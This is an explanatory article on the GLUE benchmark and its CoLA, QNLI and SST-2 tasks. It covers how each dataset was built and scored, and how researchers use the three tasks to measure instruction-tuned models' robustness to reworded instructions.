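# The GLUE benchmark and its CoLA, QNLI and SST-2 tasks as tests of robustness in instruction-tuned language models

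## What is GLUE, and what does a GLUE score measure?

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a benchmark for computer programs that process English text. It consists of nine tasks, each a collection of sentences with agreed right answers, along with a website that marks a program's answers and a public ranking. Researchers at New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind released it in 2018, mainly to compare systems that developers had trained on those nine tasks. Three of the tasks now also serve to check whether a chatbot-style model still gives correct answers after someone rewords the request or the test sentence. These are CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical), QNLI (whether a sentence answers a given question) and SST-2 (whether a film comment is positive or negative).

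### Some vocabulary

A language model is a program that estimates which words are likely to appear in a text. In pre-training, developers have the model predict missing or upcoming words in an enormous amount of ordinary writing, and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. In fine-tuning, they continue training it on labeled examples of one task. For SST-2, the examples are about 67,000 extracts from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. The resulting classifier takes a sentence and outputs one of the two labels, and it needs no instructions because it does only this task.

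In instruction tuning, developers widen the second stage by training the model on many tasks, each phrased as a written request, so that it can also carry out requests for tasks outside its training. The model needs to be told which task to do, so a researcher testing it on SST-2 writes a prompt in two parts. The instruction is the fixed text that sets the task and the form of the answer, for instance "Decide whether this comment is positive or negative and reply with one word." The sample is the test item, here a single comment, added after the instruction. Because the instruction is the same for every sample, one unlucky phrase in it can affect the answers to all of the roughly 1,800 comments in the SST-2 test set.

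Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers when nobody has altered the instruction or the input. Robustness is how well answers stay correct under changes that shouldn't affect them, such as a typing error or a synonym. Suppose a model labels 95 of 100 comments correctly, but only 80 when the instruction says "Determine" instead of "Decide". Its clean accuracy is 95%, which doesn't reflect the 15 extra mistakes caused by the new wording.

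### Nine tasks and one number

Most language systems in 2018 were built for a single task and did poorly on text unlike their training data. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) designed *GLUE* to reward models that transfer knowledge between tasks. They included both large and very small datasets, expecting that a model trained from scratch on a few hundred examples would do worse than one that had already learned something useful elsewhere. They used only existing datasets, recasting some into a new format, and preferred those that the field already considered hard and interesting. A model could have any design, as long as it could take in a sentence or a pair of sentences and return a prediction.

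| Task | What the model has to decide | Source of the text | Training items | Test items | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence acceptable English? | Books and articles on linguistics | 8,500 | 1,000 | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | Is the comment positive or negative? | Film reviews | 67,000 | 1,800 | Accuracy |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | News | 3,700 | 1,700 | Accuracy and F1 |
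| STS-B | How similar are two sentences, from 1 to 5? | Headlines, captions and other sources | 7,000 | 1,400 | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
| QQP | Do two questions mean the same? | The question site Quora | 364,000 | 391,000 | Accuracy and F1 |
| MNLI | Does one sentence entail another, contradict it, or neither? | Ten sources, including speech and fiction | 393,000 | 20,000 | Accuracy on two test sections |
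| QNLI | Does the sentence contain the answer to the question? | Wikipedia | 105,000 | 5,400 | Accuracy |
| RTE | Does one sentence entail another? | News and Wikipedia | 2,500 | 3,000 | Accuracy |
| WNLI | Does a sentence still follow once a noun replaces its pronoun? | Fiction books | 634 | 146 | Accuracy |

Accuracy can be misleading when one answer is more common than the other, so some GLUE tasks use other metrics. In QQP, 63% of the pairs are negative, so a program that always answers "different" scores 63% accuracy. The same program scores zero on F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's "same" answers that are right) and recall (the share of true "same" pairs that the model finds) as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). CoLA uses Matthews correlation for a similar reason. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for uninformed guessing, and the leaderboard multiplies it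 by 100. The two correlations for STS-B measure how closely a model's similarity ratings rise and fall with the human ones.

Anyone can download GLUE's test sentences, but not their labels. To get an official score, a team runs its model on the sentences and uploads the predictions to the GLUE website, which allows two submissions a day to keep teams from working out the labels by trial and error. Of the nine tasks, only CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI used test labels that had never been public in any form.

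Many researchers don't upload their predictions to the leaderboard. Each task also has a development set (or validation set), a smaller portion with public labels that developers use to check progress. *EmbBERT* (2025) uses this portion as its test set because the labels are public, and *NeoBERT* (2025) reports development-set scores too. An SST-2 accuracy in a recent paper may well have been measured on development-set sentences, whose labels have been online for years, rather than on the sentences used for the leaderboard.

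The headline GLUE score is a plain average of the nine task scores. Where a task has two metrics, the website averages those first. The best system that Wang and colleagues tried in 2018 shows how this works. On MRPC it had an accuracy of 78.0 and an F1 of 84.4, which makes a task score of 81.2. QQP gave 84.3 and 63.1, so 73.7. The same step yields 73.25 for STS-B and 74.3 for MNLI. In the order of the table, the total is then:

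(33.6 + 90.4 + 81.2 + 73.25 + 73.7 + 74.3 + 79.8 + 58.9 + 65.1) ÷ 9 = 70.0

The 33.6 for CoLA is a correlation times 100, but it goes into the same sum as the 90.4 for SST-2, which is the percentage of comments the system labeled correctly. The 65.1 for WNLI is the score for always giving the more common label. The GLUE team entered it in place of the system's own score because none of the 2018 systems beat it.

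Weighting the tasks equally also makes some test items count far more than others. WNLI has 146 test items and MNLI has about 20,000, so one WNLI item moves the average as much as roughly 137 MNLI items. The GLUE team kept equal weights in its follow-up benchmark, SuperGLUE, explaining that it had no fair criterion for choosing others.

### The diagnostic set

GLUE also has 1,100 examples that do not count toward the average. To test what kinds of language a model could handle, GLUE's makers listed 33 phenomena, from double negation to world knowledge. They looked for real sentences that could illustrate each one and edited them into pairs with nearly the same words. The model has to say whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither, and then do the same with the order reversed. In one pair, never having seen a hummingbird entails never having seen one that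 was not flying. The reverse does not follow, because someone who has never seen a hummingbird at rest may have seen one in the air.

The diagnostic score is R3, a version of Matthews correlation for three labels, again multiplied by 100. Six language-processing researchers who labeled a sample of 100 examples averaged 80. The system with the GLUE average of 70.0 scored 22. The highest diagnostic score of any 2018 system was 28, from a model whose GLUE average was only 66.5.

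The scores of 70 and 22 are on different scales, so the gap between them doesn't directly measure hidden weakness. Guessing scores zero on R3 but about 50 on most of the nine tasks. The swap in the ranking is partly due to differences in MNLI performance. The diagnostic test uses only a system's MNLI classifier, and the 66.5 model, which had a separate network for each task, was better at MNLI (76.9 and 76.7 on the two test sections, against 74.1 and 74.5). Wang and colleagues suspected that joint training on the other tasks had interfered with the other model's MNLI performance. The human score of 80 is on the same scale as the models' diagnostic scores, and the gap is large. On restrictivity examples, which often depend on what a word like "all" or "some" ranges over, the 28-point model scored −26, worse than guessing.

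The makers picked the examples in this set by hand, so they did not expect the results to reflect overall performance or success in real applications. They advised using the set to compare models, but not to compare results across phenomena, and they meant it as a tool for analyzing errors rather than a second benchmark.

### From 70.0 to past the human estimate

The nine tasks did not stay difficult for long. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun et al., 2019) reports that OpenAI's first GPT model scored 72.8 and Google's BERT scored 80.2. By May 24, 2019, BigBird, a fine-tuned variant of BERT, had the top score of 83.9.

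GLUE had no consistent human score until Nangia and Bowman (2019) produced one in *Human vs. Muppet*. They hired crowdworkers, gave them brief instructions and 20 practice examples for each task, and excluded anyone who got fewer than 65% of the practice examples right. For each task, they drew 500 test items at random (145 for WNLI), collected labels from five workers per item, and took the majority answer. These answers scored an average of 87.1 across the tasks.

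Nangia and Bowman called this estimate of human performance conservative, and the details support this. On CoLA, the crowdworkers scored 66.4, while an earlier panel of five expert annotators scored 71.3. On QQP, the crowdworkers' F1 was 59.5 and BigBird's was 72.7, but BigBird had trained on 364,000 Quora pairs and the workers had practiced on 20. Nangia and Bowman also could not find a short set of instructions that reproduced the dataset's labels. Much of BigBird's lead on QQP may therefore come from familiarity with how that dataset was labeled.

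They also fine-tuned BERT on no more than 500 examples per task, which lowered its average from 80.5 to 68.5. On the test items where all five workers agreed, people scored 93.7 and BERT 83.5, though choosing items by human agreement favors the humans.

"Human performance" on GLUE means the scores of non-experts after a few minutes' practice. Models passed that mark within weeks. In early July 2019 the best average was 88.4, and the top system outscored the crowdworkers on four of the nine tasks. Performance on the diagnostic set was 42 at the time, about half the human figure. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which treats GLUE as a warning about single-number leaderboards, dates its saturation to roughly two years after launch, though the average alone took little more than one year.

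Models took longer to match people on some individual tasks. According to Microsoft, the last two were MNLI and RTE, and its T-NLRv5 model matched human performance on both. SuperGLUE followed in 2019 with eight harder tasks, and in January 2021 Microsoft reported that its DeBERTa model had also passed the human estimate on that benchmark, by 89.9 to 89.8.

The top score on the GLUE leaderboard kept rising in very small steps. On January 1, 2022, the top entry was Vega v1, with an average score of 91.3. Wuhan University and the Chinese retailer JD.com developed the model, which has 1.3 billion parameters. In October 2022, Microsoft announced that its multilingual model T-ULRv6 had taken first place, which implies a top average of at least 91.3.

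Scores at the top of the GLUE leaderboard are very close. Vega v1 led the runner-up by 0.1 points. It scored 97.9 on WNLI against the runner-up's 95.9, a difference of three items in a test set of 146. Each task makes up a ninth of the average, so those three items added about 0.2 points to Vega v1's average, more than its lead.

Vega v1 got its WNLI score through a procedure that Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2023) call transductive fine-tuning in *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation*. They had their model guess the labels of the test sentences, added those guesses to the training data, trained it again, and repeated this until the model stopped changing. They never had the true labels, but a score from this procedure reflects adaptation to the particular test sentences as well as skill at the task. The SuperGLUE rules forbid any use of unlabeled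 test data in developing a system.

Developers of encoders, relatively small models that turn text into numerical representations for jobs such as search and classification, still use GLUE. *NeoBERT* acknowledged that GLUE's limitations have long been known, but reported a score because other papers do and readers want to compare models. In October 2026, *UltraBERT* still reported GLUE results, including an average of 90.8 for Ettin, an encoder with 395 million parameters. That average covers eight tasks and leaves out WNLI. On the same eight tasks, Vega v1's average drops from 91.3 to 90.4, so two GLUE averages are comparable only if they cover the same tasks.

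### What the average covers

A high GLUE average is good evidence that a system, after training on examples of a task, can label very similar English sentences the way the dataset's annotators did. For most of the tasks, the training and test items come from the same collection effort. However, one section of the MNLI test set uses genres that are missing from the training data, part of CoLA's test set comes from different publications, and the QQP test set has a different mix of labels. GLUE includes these results in the same average, so a reader cannot see these differences in the overall score.

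GLUE's name suggests a broader measure than this. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that no finite set of datasets can represent general language understanding, and that GLUE's tasks were chosen for convenience, without a theory of linguistic skill. They write that the GLUE team gathered about 30 proposals and filtered out those with licensing problems or complicated formats, but this seems to be a mix-up with SuperGLUE, whose paper describes that process. Their objection still stands, because the GLUE team did choose existing datasets based on their reputation.

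Raji and colleagues add that GLUE tests only one language, neglects pragmatics (what a speaker means beyond the literal words) and does not examine negation properly. They are only partly right about negation, because GLUE's diagnostic set covers it in several forms, though that set does not count toward the average. GLUE's format is also restrictive, as its creators conceded when they designed its successor. In every task except STS-B, which uses similarity ratings, the model chooses between two or three labels for a sentence or a pair of sentences. The average does not measure how well a model can follow a long document, hold a conversation or write a paragraph.

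A GLUE score also does not measure robustness to changes in wording. Each test item appears in only one phrasing, so a system can depend on that phrasing without losing points. The fine-tuned classifiers that filled the leaderboard received no instructions, so their scores cannot show how changing the instruction affects an instruction-tuned model.

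## How were CoLA, QNLI and SST-2 built, and what does each ask of a model?

An instruction-tuned model may have little more than a short instruction from which to work out what counts as a right answer. How much that instruction has to explain depends on what the labels mean, and the labels in CoLA, QNLI and SST-2 were produced in very different ways.

### CoLA: sentences from linguistics books

Linguists often support claims about grammar with invented sentences, some that native speakers accept and some that they reject. By convention, an asterisk marks the rejected ones. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, gathered 10,657 such sentences from 23 publications into the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, or CoLA. The largest source is an undergraduate syntax textbook, followed by a reference work on English verbs and a 1967 dissertation largely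 about how English forms questions.

The linguistics literature solved a practical problem, because native speakers rarely write unacceptable sentences. Earlier researchers had produced them artificially, for instance by deleting words from real sentences or by machine-translating them into another language and back. A linguist's bad example tends to be very close to a good sentence and to have one identifiable fault. In the corpus, these faults fall into three broad groups:

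| Sentence | Label | The fault |
|---|---|---|
| They can sing. | Acceptable | None |
| The men would have been all working. | Acceptable | None |
| Maryann should leaving. | Unacceptable | Wrong form of the verb |
| What did Bill buy potatoes and? | Unacceptable | The question word replaces half of a phrase joined by "and" |
| Kim persuaded it to rain. | Unacceptable | "Persuade" needs someone who can be persuaded |

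Wherever possible, Warstadt and colleagues kept the judgment printed in the source, and they collected no new labels for the corpus. Fewer than 3% of the examples had an intermediate mark, such as one or two question marks, and the team either dropped these or counted them as unacceptable. They also edited some sentences by hand. When a source put an optional word in brackets, they made two items, such as the acceptable "Betsy buttered the toast" and the unacceptable "Betsy buttered at the toast". They expanded fragments into full sentences and replaced rare words that would not have been in the vocabularies of models at the time.

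Warstadt and colleagues left out of CoLA four kinds of sentence that linguists also mark as bad. The first kind breaks a rule that people learn at school rather than by growing up with the language, such as the rule against ending a sentence with a preposition. Their first example of acceptable English, "What did Betsy paint a picture of?", breaks that rule. The other three kinds are sentences that are odd only because of how the world works, sentences that are fine but cannot have the meaning the linguist was discussing, and sentences with impossible words such as "arrivable." CoLA's labels therefore reflect what sounds possible to a native speaker, which is narrower than a style guide's sense of "correct English." An instruction to judge whether a sentence is "grammatically correct" doesn't specify which sense applies.

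The in-domain part of the corpus comes from 17 of the publications and has 8,551 training, 527 development and 530 test sentences. The out-of-domain part comes from the other six and has no training sentences, only 516 for development and 533 for testing. A model that has only learned the habits of particular authors, or the constructions they write about, should do worse on the out-of-domain part. The best model in the 2018 paper did, with a Matthews correlation of 0.34 on the in-domain test sentences and 0.28 on the out-of-domain ones. This gap depends heavily on which publications are held out. When the team tried five other divisions with a similar model, the in-domain score ranged from slightly below the out-of-domain score to 0.16 above it. GLUE combines the test sentences from both parts into one set of 1,063 and reports a single score.

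To test whether other people would reproduce CoLA's labels, Warstadt and colleagues asked five linguistics PhD students, all native speakers, to judge 200 of its sentences. On average, each student agreed with the corpus on 86.1% of them. The students' majority vote agreed with it on 87%, with a Matthews correlation of 0.71. Individual students agreed with the majority vote 93% of the time on average. The researchers attributed the disagreement with the corpus to missing context, dialect differences and, in a small share of cases, scanning errors.

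Nangia and Bowman gave the crowdworkers who scored 66.4 a different description of the task. They told the workers that someone had spoken the sentence and asked them to decide whether the speaker was a native speaker of English, paying attention to fluency and ignoring the topic. They also gave three examples of each label, including "Sue gave to Bill a book" as incorrect. Nangia and Bowman think the students scored higher because they had training in linguistics. That is plausible, although the two groups also judged different sentences.

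### How the Matthews correlation works

In CoLA as a whole, 70.5% of the sentences are acceptable, but the share ranges from 57% to 85% depending on the publication they come from. As with QQP, a program that always gave the more common answer would score above 50% on accuracy.

The Matthews correlation starts from four counts. Taking "acceptable" as the positive class, true positives (TP) are acceptable sentences that the model accepts, and false negatives (FN) are acceptable sentences that it rejects. True negatives (TN) are unacceptable sentences that it rejects, and false positives (FP) are unacceptable sentences that it accepts. The score is:

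(TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN)]

Suppose a test set has 700 acceptable and 300 unacceptable sentences. A model correctly classifies 630 of the acceptable sentences and 150 of the unacceptable ones, so its accuracy is 78%. It wrongly rejects 70 sentences and wrongly accepts 150. The numerator of its Matthews correlation is 630 × 150 − 150 × 70 = 84,000. The denominator is the square root of 780 × 700 × 300 × 220, or about 189,800, so the correlation is about 0.44.

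For the program that always answers "acceptable," TN and FN are both zero, so the top and bottom of the fraction are zero and the score is undefined. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, justify setting it to 0. They replace the zeros in the counts with a tiny number and show that the result approaches 0 as that number shrinks.

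| Model | Acceptable sentences right (of 700) | Unacceptable sentences right (of 300) | Accuracy | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "acceptable" | 700 | 0 | 70% | 0 |
| Stronger on acceptable sentences | 630 | 150 | 78% | 0.44 |
| Equally strong on both | 546 | 234 | 78% | 0.53 |

The last two models in the table make the same number of mistakes, so they have the same accuracy, but the Matthews correlation is higher for the one that does equally well on both classes. F1, which GLUE uses for some other unbalanced tasks, would not have solved the problem. It ignores true negatives, so the program that always answers "acceptable" would have an F1 of 0.82. If "unacceptable" were the positive class, the same answers would have an F1 of 0. Chicco and Jurman point out that the Matthews correlation stays the same when the two classes are swapped.

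### QNLI: questions matched with sentences

QNLI is derived from *SQuAD*, a reading test. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) took paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions about each paragraph. The workers also highlighted the shortest piece of the paragraph that answered each question. This produced 107,785 questions with answers. In SQuAD, a model reads a question and its paragraph and has to find the answer.

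One of the paragraphs is about rain and snow. A worker asked, "What causes precipitation to fall?" and highlighted "gravity" in the opening sentence, which defines precipitation as condensed water vapor that falls under gravity. Later sentences list forms of precipitation, explain how droplets merge inside a cloud and define a shower, but don't contain the answer.

GLUE's makers wanted a task with a sentence pair and two possible labels, so they converted SQuAD automatically. Wang and colleagues describe the procedure, which has four steps:

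1. They paired each question with each sentence of its paragraph. Four sentences from the precipitation paragraph make four pairs, one with the answer and three without.
2. They measured how similar each sentence was to the question. For this they used GloVe, a published list that assigns each word a series of numbers, with similar numbers for words that occur in similar contexts. Averaging the numbers of all the words in a sentence gives one series for the whole sentence, which they could compare with the series for the question.
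3. They kept all the cases in which the most similar sentence was not the one with the answer.
4. They added an equal number of cases in which the most similar sentence did have the answer, but another sentence came a close second.

The selection matters because shared words are a good clue in SQuAD. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that counts of matching words helped their model pick the right sentence. They had tried to limit this overlap by asking workers to write questions in their own words and disabling copy and paste, but a question about droplets and ice crystals is still likely to share words with the sentence that answers it. If GLUE had included every pair, a program could have done well by choosing the sentence that looked most like the question. In the pairs GLUE includes, that sentence has the answer only half the time.

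Another SQuAD question, about what collection the V&A Theatre & Performance galleries hold, shows how a wrong sentence can look like the best match. One sentence in the passage gives the galleries' full name and opening date. A later sentence contains the answer, a national collection of material about live performance, but refers to the galleries only as "They." The sentence with the date shares more words with the question, so the ranking might well put it first.

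The same example shows a weakness of the conversion. A SQuAD reader has the whole paragraph and can see whom "They" refers to, but a model doing QNLI sees only one sentence when deciding whether it contains the answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 192 questions by hand and found that 13.6% required combining information from several sentences. The share in QNLI may differ, since the selection favored some kinds of question over others, but some of its pairs probably require the model to guess what a pronoun refers to.

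The labels in QNLI are "entailment" if the sentence contains the answer to the question and "not_entailment" if it does not. The names come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. They fit loosely, since a question is not a claim that could follow from anything. Hugging Face's *GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation benchmark)*, a download page for the nine tasks, includes a typical negative pair. The question is "When did the third Digimon series begin?" and the sentence is about how *Digimon Tamers* is darker and more realistic than other seasons of the show. The sentence is on the right subject but has no date. In a positive pair from SQuAD, the question is what the Rankine cycle is sometimes called, and the sentence contains the answer, that it is sometimes referred to as a practical Carnot cycle. The model has to recognize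 that "called" and "referred to as" mean the same here.

QNLI has 104,743 training pairs and 5,463 each for development and testing, and the two labels are about equally common. It has more pairs than SQuAD has questions, so some questions must appear in more than one pair. GLUE scores each pair separately. The current data are a second release, because the first allowed an easier way of solving the task.

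### SST-2: opinions about films

The sentences in SST-2 come from film reviews on the website Rotten Tomatoes. Pang and Lee published 10,662 short extracts from the site in 2005, half of them positive and half negative. Each label reflected the reviewer's overall opinion of the film, even if the extract itself was lukewarm or hard to interpret.

Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, replaced these labels with readers' ratings. They wanted to study how the sentiment of a sentence arises from its parts, so they needed ratings of the parts as well. A parsing program split the extracts into 11,855 sentences and divided each into smaller and smaller phrases, down to single words. This produced 215,154 different phrases, and three crowdworkers rated each one.

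The workers rated phrases on a slider with 25 positions, from very negative to very positive, starting at neutral. They saw the phrases in random order so that the surrounding text would not influence their ratings. Most workers used only a few positions, and Socher and colleagues merged the ratings into five classes: very negative, negative, neutral, positive and very positive. Workers rated most short phrases and many full sentences as neutral. Strong opinions were more common in longer phrases.

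The "2" in SST-2 stands for its two classes. Socher and colleagues left out the neutral sentences and kept only the distinction between negative and positive. This removed about a fifth of the sentences and left 6,920 for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing. The task is easier because many of the sentences on which readers had no clear opinion are gone. "Neutral" is also never a correct answer. An instruction has to make this clear, since a model that calls a mild comment neutral will be marked wrong even if the description is reasonable.

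Wang and colleagues wrote that GLUE uses only the labels of whole sentences. This fits the development and test sets, which have 872 and 1,821 items. But the training set that Hugging Face distributes has 67,349 items, almost ten times the number of full training sentences, and the extra items are phrases. One phrase, "hide new secretions from the parental units," is labeled "negative." Out of context, it is hard to tell what the phrase has to do with a film or whether the reviewer liked it.

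SST-2 trains a model on phrases and tests it on sentences. The phrase ratings help the model learn which parts of a sentence carry the sentiment, and Socher and colleagues found that even simple methods improved when they trained on them. But many of the phrases overlap, since a phrase and the longer phrase around it can both be training items, so the 67,349 items contain much less variety than 67,349 separate comments would. Short phrases are also less likely to contain the constructions that make full sentences difficult. In one sentence from the corpus, for example, the reviewer admits that a film has slow and repetitive parts, then adds that it has enough spice to stay interesting. The sentence is positive overall, even though its first half is negative.

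Researchers who test an instruction-tuned model with an instruction alone don't use the training set. If they add a few solved examples to the prompt, the training set is an obvious source. Examples drawn at random from it would mostly be fragments, while the test items are complete sentences.

Negation is another difficulty. Socher and colleagues took 21 positive sentences and negated them, for instance by changing "most compelling" to "least compelling." A method that counted single words and pairs of neighboring words detected the change to negative in only 19% of cases. Their network, which built a representation of the sentence phrase by phrase, detected it in 71%. Negating a negative sentence has a weaker effect. A film that is "not terrible" is less bad than a terrible one, but not necessarily good.

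### Form, relation and evaluation

CoLA tests judgments about the form of a sentence, QNLI about the relation between two texts, and SST-2 about the attitude a sentence expresses. The scores of simple systems show how much each task depends on more than word choice. Wang and colleagues tested a classifier trained on the average of each sentence's GloVe word vectors. Because averaging ignores word order, the classifier could not tell "Bo read the book" from "Bo the book read." It scored 0 on CoLA but reached 80.0% accuracy on SST-2, where words like "dull" and "wonderful" are often enough to identify the attitude.

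It also labeled 72.1% of the QNLI pairs correctly, well above the 50% expected from guessing, so the selection by similarity had not removed every word-level clue. One possible clue is the type of question. If a question begins with "When," a sentence with no date or year is unlikely to contain the answer. A classifier could learn this from averages without working out what the sentence says about the subject.

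| | CoLA | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One sentence | A question and a sentence | One sentence |
| The label depends on | Whether native speakers would accept the sentence | Whether the sentence contains the answer | Whether the opinion is positive or negative |
| Meaning of label 0 | Unacceptable | Contains the answer | Negative |
| Meaning of label 1 | Acceptable | Does not contain the answer | Positive |
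| Averaged word vectors | 0.0 | 72.1 | 80.0 |
| BERT, at most 500 training examples | 37.2 | 85.7 | 88.1 |
| BERT, all training examples | 60.5 | 92.7 | 94.9 |
| Crowdworkers | 66.4 | 91.2 | 97.8 |

The CoLA scores in the table are Matthews correlations times 100, and the others are percentages of correct answers. The figures for BERT and the crowdworkers are from Nangia and Bowman, who used the first release of QNLI. With 500 training examples, BERT came within about seven points of its score with the full training set on QNLI and SST-2, but it lost more than a third of its score on CoLA. Nangia and Bowman suggest that BERT needed few examples for QNLI partly because its pre-training text included English Wikipedia, the source of QNLI's sentences. People writing instructions for these tasks can easily confuse the numeric labels, since 1 means "yes" in CoLA but "no" in QNLI.

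The same sentence can pose different problems in the three tasks. "Sue gave to Bill a book" is unacceptable by CoLA's standard, although its meaning is clear. Paired with the question "What did Sue give Bill?", it would be labeled as containing the answer in QNLI. It expresses no opinion, so it would not belong in SST-2. Changing it to "Sue gave a book to Bill" would make it acceptable in CoLA without changing its QNLI label.

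## Why are these three tasks used to test instruction-tuned models?

CoLA, QNLI and SST-2 store their labels as numbers, but an instruction-tuned model replies in text. To score such a model, researchers have to turn each item into a written request and turn the reply into a number, and both steps affect the result.

### From a label to a written answer

The fine-tuned classifiers of 2018 needed no instructions. They calculated a score for each label and returned the label with the highest score, so even a wrong answer was always one of the task's labels.

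*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper on Google's T5 model, gave every task text as input and text as output. T5 had to write the word "entailment" where a classifier would have selected a number, so it could also write a word that wasn't a permitted answer, such as the paper's example, "hamburger." The T5 team counted any such output as wrong, though they never saw one from their trained models. Those models had learned each task from labeled examples, which always used the permitted words. A model given only an instruction has to learn those words from the instruction.

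In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) tested two instruction-tuned models on CoLA, QNLI and SST-2, with six instructions for each task. Half of the instructions are task-oriented and describe the job, as in "Analyze the tone of this statement and respond with either 'positive' or 'negative'." The other half are role-oriented and give the model a part to play, as in "Acting as a sentiment evaluator, identify if the given sentence is 'positive' or 'negative'." None of the six SST-2 instructions mentions films. All six CoLA instructions ask about grammar, without explaining whether rules taught at school count.

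These instructions come from PromptBench, a software library for testing language models. Its tutorial, *Basic Usage*, shows how to score SST-2 answers. For example, the item "contains no wit, only labored gags" has the label 0, for negative. The program combines the instruction and the item, sends them to the model and tidies up the reply. It then converts "positive" to 1, "negative" to 0 and any other reply to −1. No SST-2 item has the label −1, so the program would mark "unfavorable" wrong, just as it would "positive."

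A few-shot prompt gives the model more help by including solved examples, which show it what form its answer should take. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a large study of perturbed instructions, drew three examples at random from the training set and placed them between the instruction and the sample. In the SST-2 prompt printed in the paper, all three examples are fragments.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how well models did before anyone perturbed the instructions. These are some of their average accuracies, in percent:

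| Model | SST-2 | CoLA | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 | 95.9 | 86.1 | 93.7 |
| Flan-T5-large | 94.8 | 76.1 | 85.1 |
| ChatGPT | 92.9 | 78.9 | 77.5 |
| Llama2-13B-chat | 90.3 | 74.5 | 14.9 |
| Vicuna-13B | 21.1 | 35.3 | 27.8 |
| Dolly-6B | 47.8 | 4.9 | 0.05 |

Random guessing between two permitted answers would score about 50% on any of these tasks. Dolly, a small model from Databricks, scored 0.05% on QNLI. If it had been giving permitted answers, it would have had to identify nearly every correct answer and then choose the opposite. A much more likely explanation is that Dolly hardly ever gave a reply that the program could match to a label. The same problem probably affected Llama 2, which scored 90.3% on SST-2 but only 14.9% on QNLI. "Positive" is a natural answer to a question about tone, but few people would answer "entailment" when asked whether a sentence answers a question.

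### Reasons for the choice

Agrawal and colleagues chose the three tasks because models already did well on them and because earlier work had found large losses when the instruction changed. High clean accuracy matters because a model that already fails at a task has little accuracy to lose. On SST-2, four of the six models in the table have clean accuracy high enough for a large drop. Vicuna starts at only 21.1%, so its losses are hard to interpret, although Zhu and colleagues kept it in their main tests.

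Both research teams scored CoLA by accuracy rather than Matthews correlation, so a model that called every sentence acceptable would get about 70%. Flan-T5-large scored 76.1%, so it would lose only about six points if a perturbed instruction made it answer "acceptable" every time. A larger drop would mean that it had started rejecting acceptable sentences or writing answers that matched neither label.

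In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, QNLI had the largest average loss of 13 datasets. Tasks with known large losses are useful for comparing repairs because there is a clear loss to repair, but results on them are likely to overstate how much accuracy a model loses on a typical task.

The three tasks also come with labels, so nobody has to grade the replies. The clean and perturbed runs use the same labels, so labeling mistakes tend to lower both scores, but the effects do not always cancel out. The linguistics students' majority vote disagreed with CoLA's labels on 13% of the sentences they judged. If a new instruction changes a model's answer from CoLA's label to the students' answer, measured accuracy falls even though the new answer is defensible.

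Each task has only two labels, which keeps scoring simple. One repair that Agrawal and colleagues tested takes the majority answer across five versions of an instruction, and this vote cannot tie if every reply is one of the two labels. The drawback is that guessing is often right. A model that could no longer follow the instruction, but still gave one of the labels, would be correct about half the time, compared with about a quarter of the time if there were four labels.

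Short items and one-word answers also reduce the computation needed. A search program looks for a damaging change to an instruction by trying many versions and scoring them on the data. Zhu and colleagues needed an average of about 100 passes through a dataset for each perturbed instruction. With the 872 development sentences of SST-2, that is about 87,200 replies for a single instruction.

They still had to economize, so they used at most 1,000 items from each GLUE task, and only 200 for ChatGPT and GPT-4. They tested GPT-4 on the perturbed instructions they had found for ChatGPT instead of running a separate search. An accuracy of 80% measured on 200 items has a margin of error of about plus or minus 5.5 points, so small effects are hard to detect.

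The three tasks test different skills, which makes it less likely that a result depends on something peculiar to grammar or film reviews. But all three use two labels, so a similar drop in performance on each would be good evidence about short classification tasks and much weaker evidence about summarizing or programming.

The three tasks also differ in how much a model needs the instruction. Agrawal and colleagues did not let their search program alter the answer words. Even if the rest of an SST-2 instruction were unreadable, the words "positive" and "negative" would still make the task fairly obvious. QNLI's answer words, "entailment" and "not_entailment", reveal less about what a model should do with a question and a sentence.

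Finally, researchers can reuse datasets and instructions from earlier work, which makes it easier to check a method on familiar material. However, scores from different papers are not directly comparable. Zhu and colleagues used up to 1,000 QNLI pairs, while Agrawal and colleagues used about 5,500 and tested a newer Llama model, so comparisons between methods are safest within a single study.

### Why CoLA works only when the instruction changes

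Before researchers began perturbing instructions, they mostly tested robustness by altering the test items. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built AdvGLUE, a benchmark of altered GLUE items. It includes SST-2 and QNLI but not CoLA, because there were "no well-defined automatic adversarial attacks" for that task. They do not explain this further, but note elsewhere that adding distracting text to a sentence can affect its acceptability.

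A single typing error can make a CoLA label wrong. CoLA correctly labels "They can sing" as acceptable. If someone adds an "s" to the last word, the sentence becomes "They can sings," which is unacceptable, but the stored label is still "acceptable." If a model then correctly answers "unacceptable," the program marks the answer wrong.

Other typing errors leave the correct CoLA label unclear. Some readers would accept "They can sinng" as a sentence with a spelling mistake, and others would reject it because "sinng" isn't a word. CoLA leaves out sentences with impossible words, so it offers little guidance on such cases. SST-2 rarely has this problem, because a comment that calls a film "wonderfull" is still positive.

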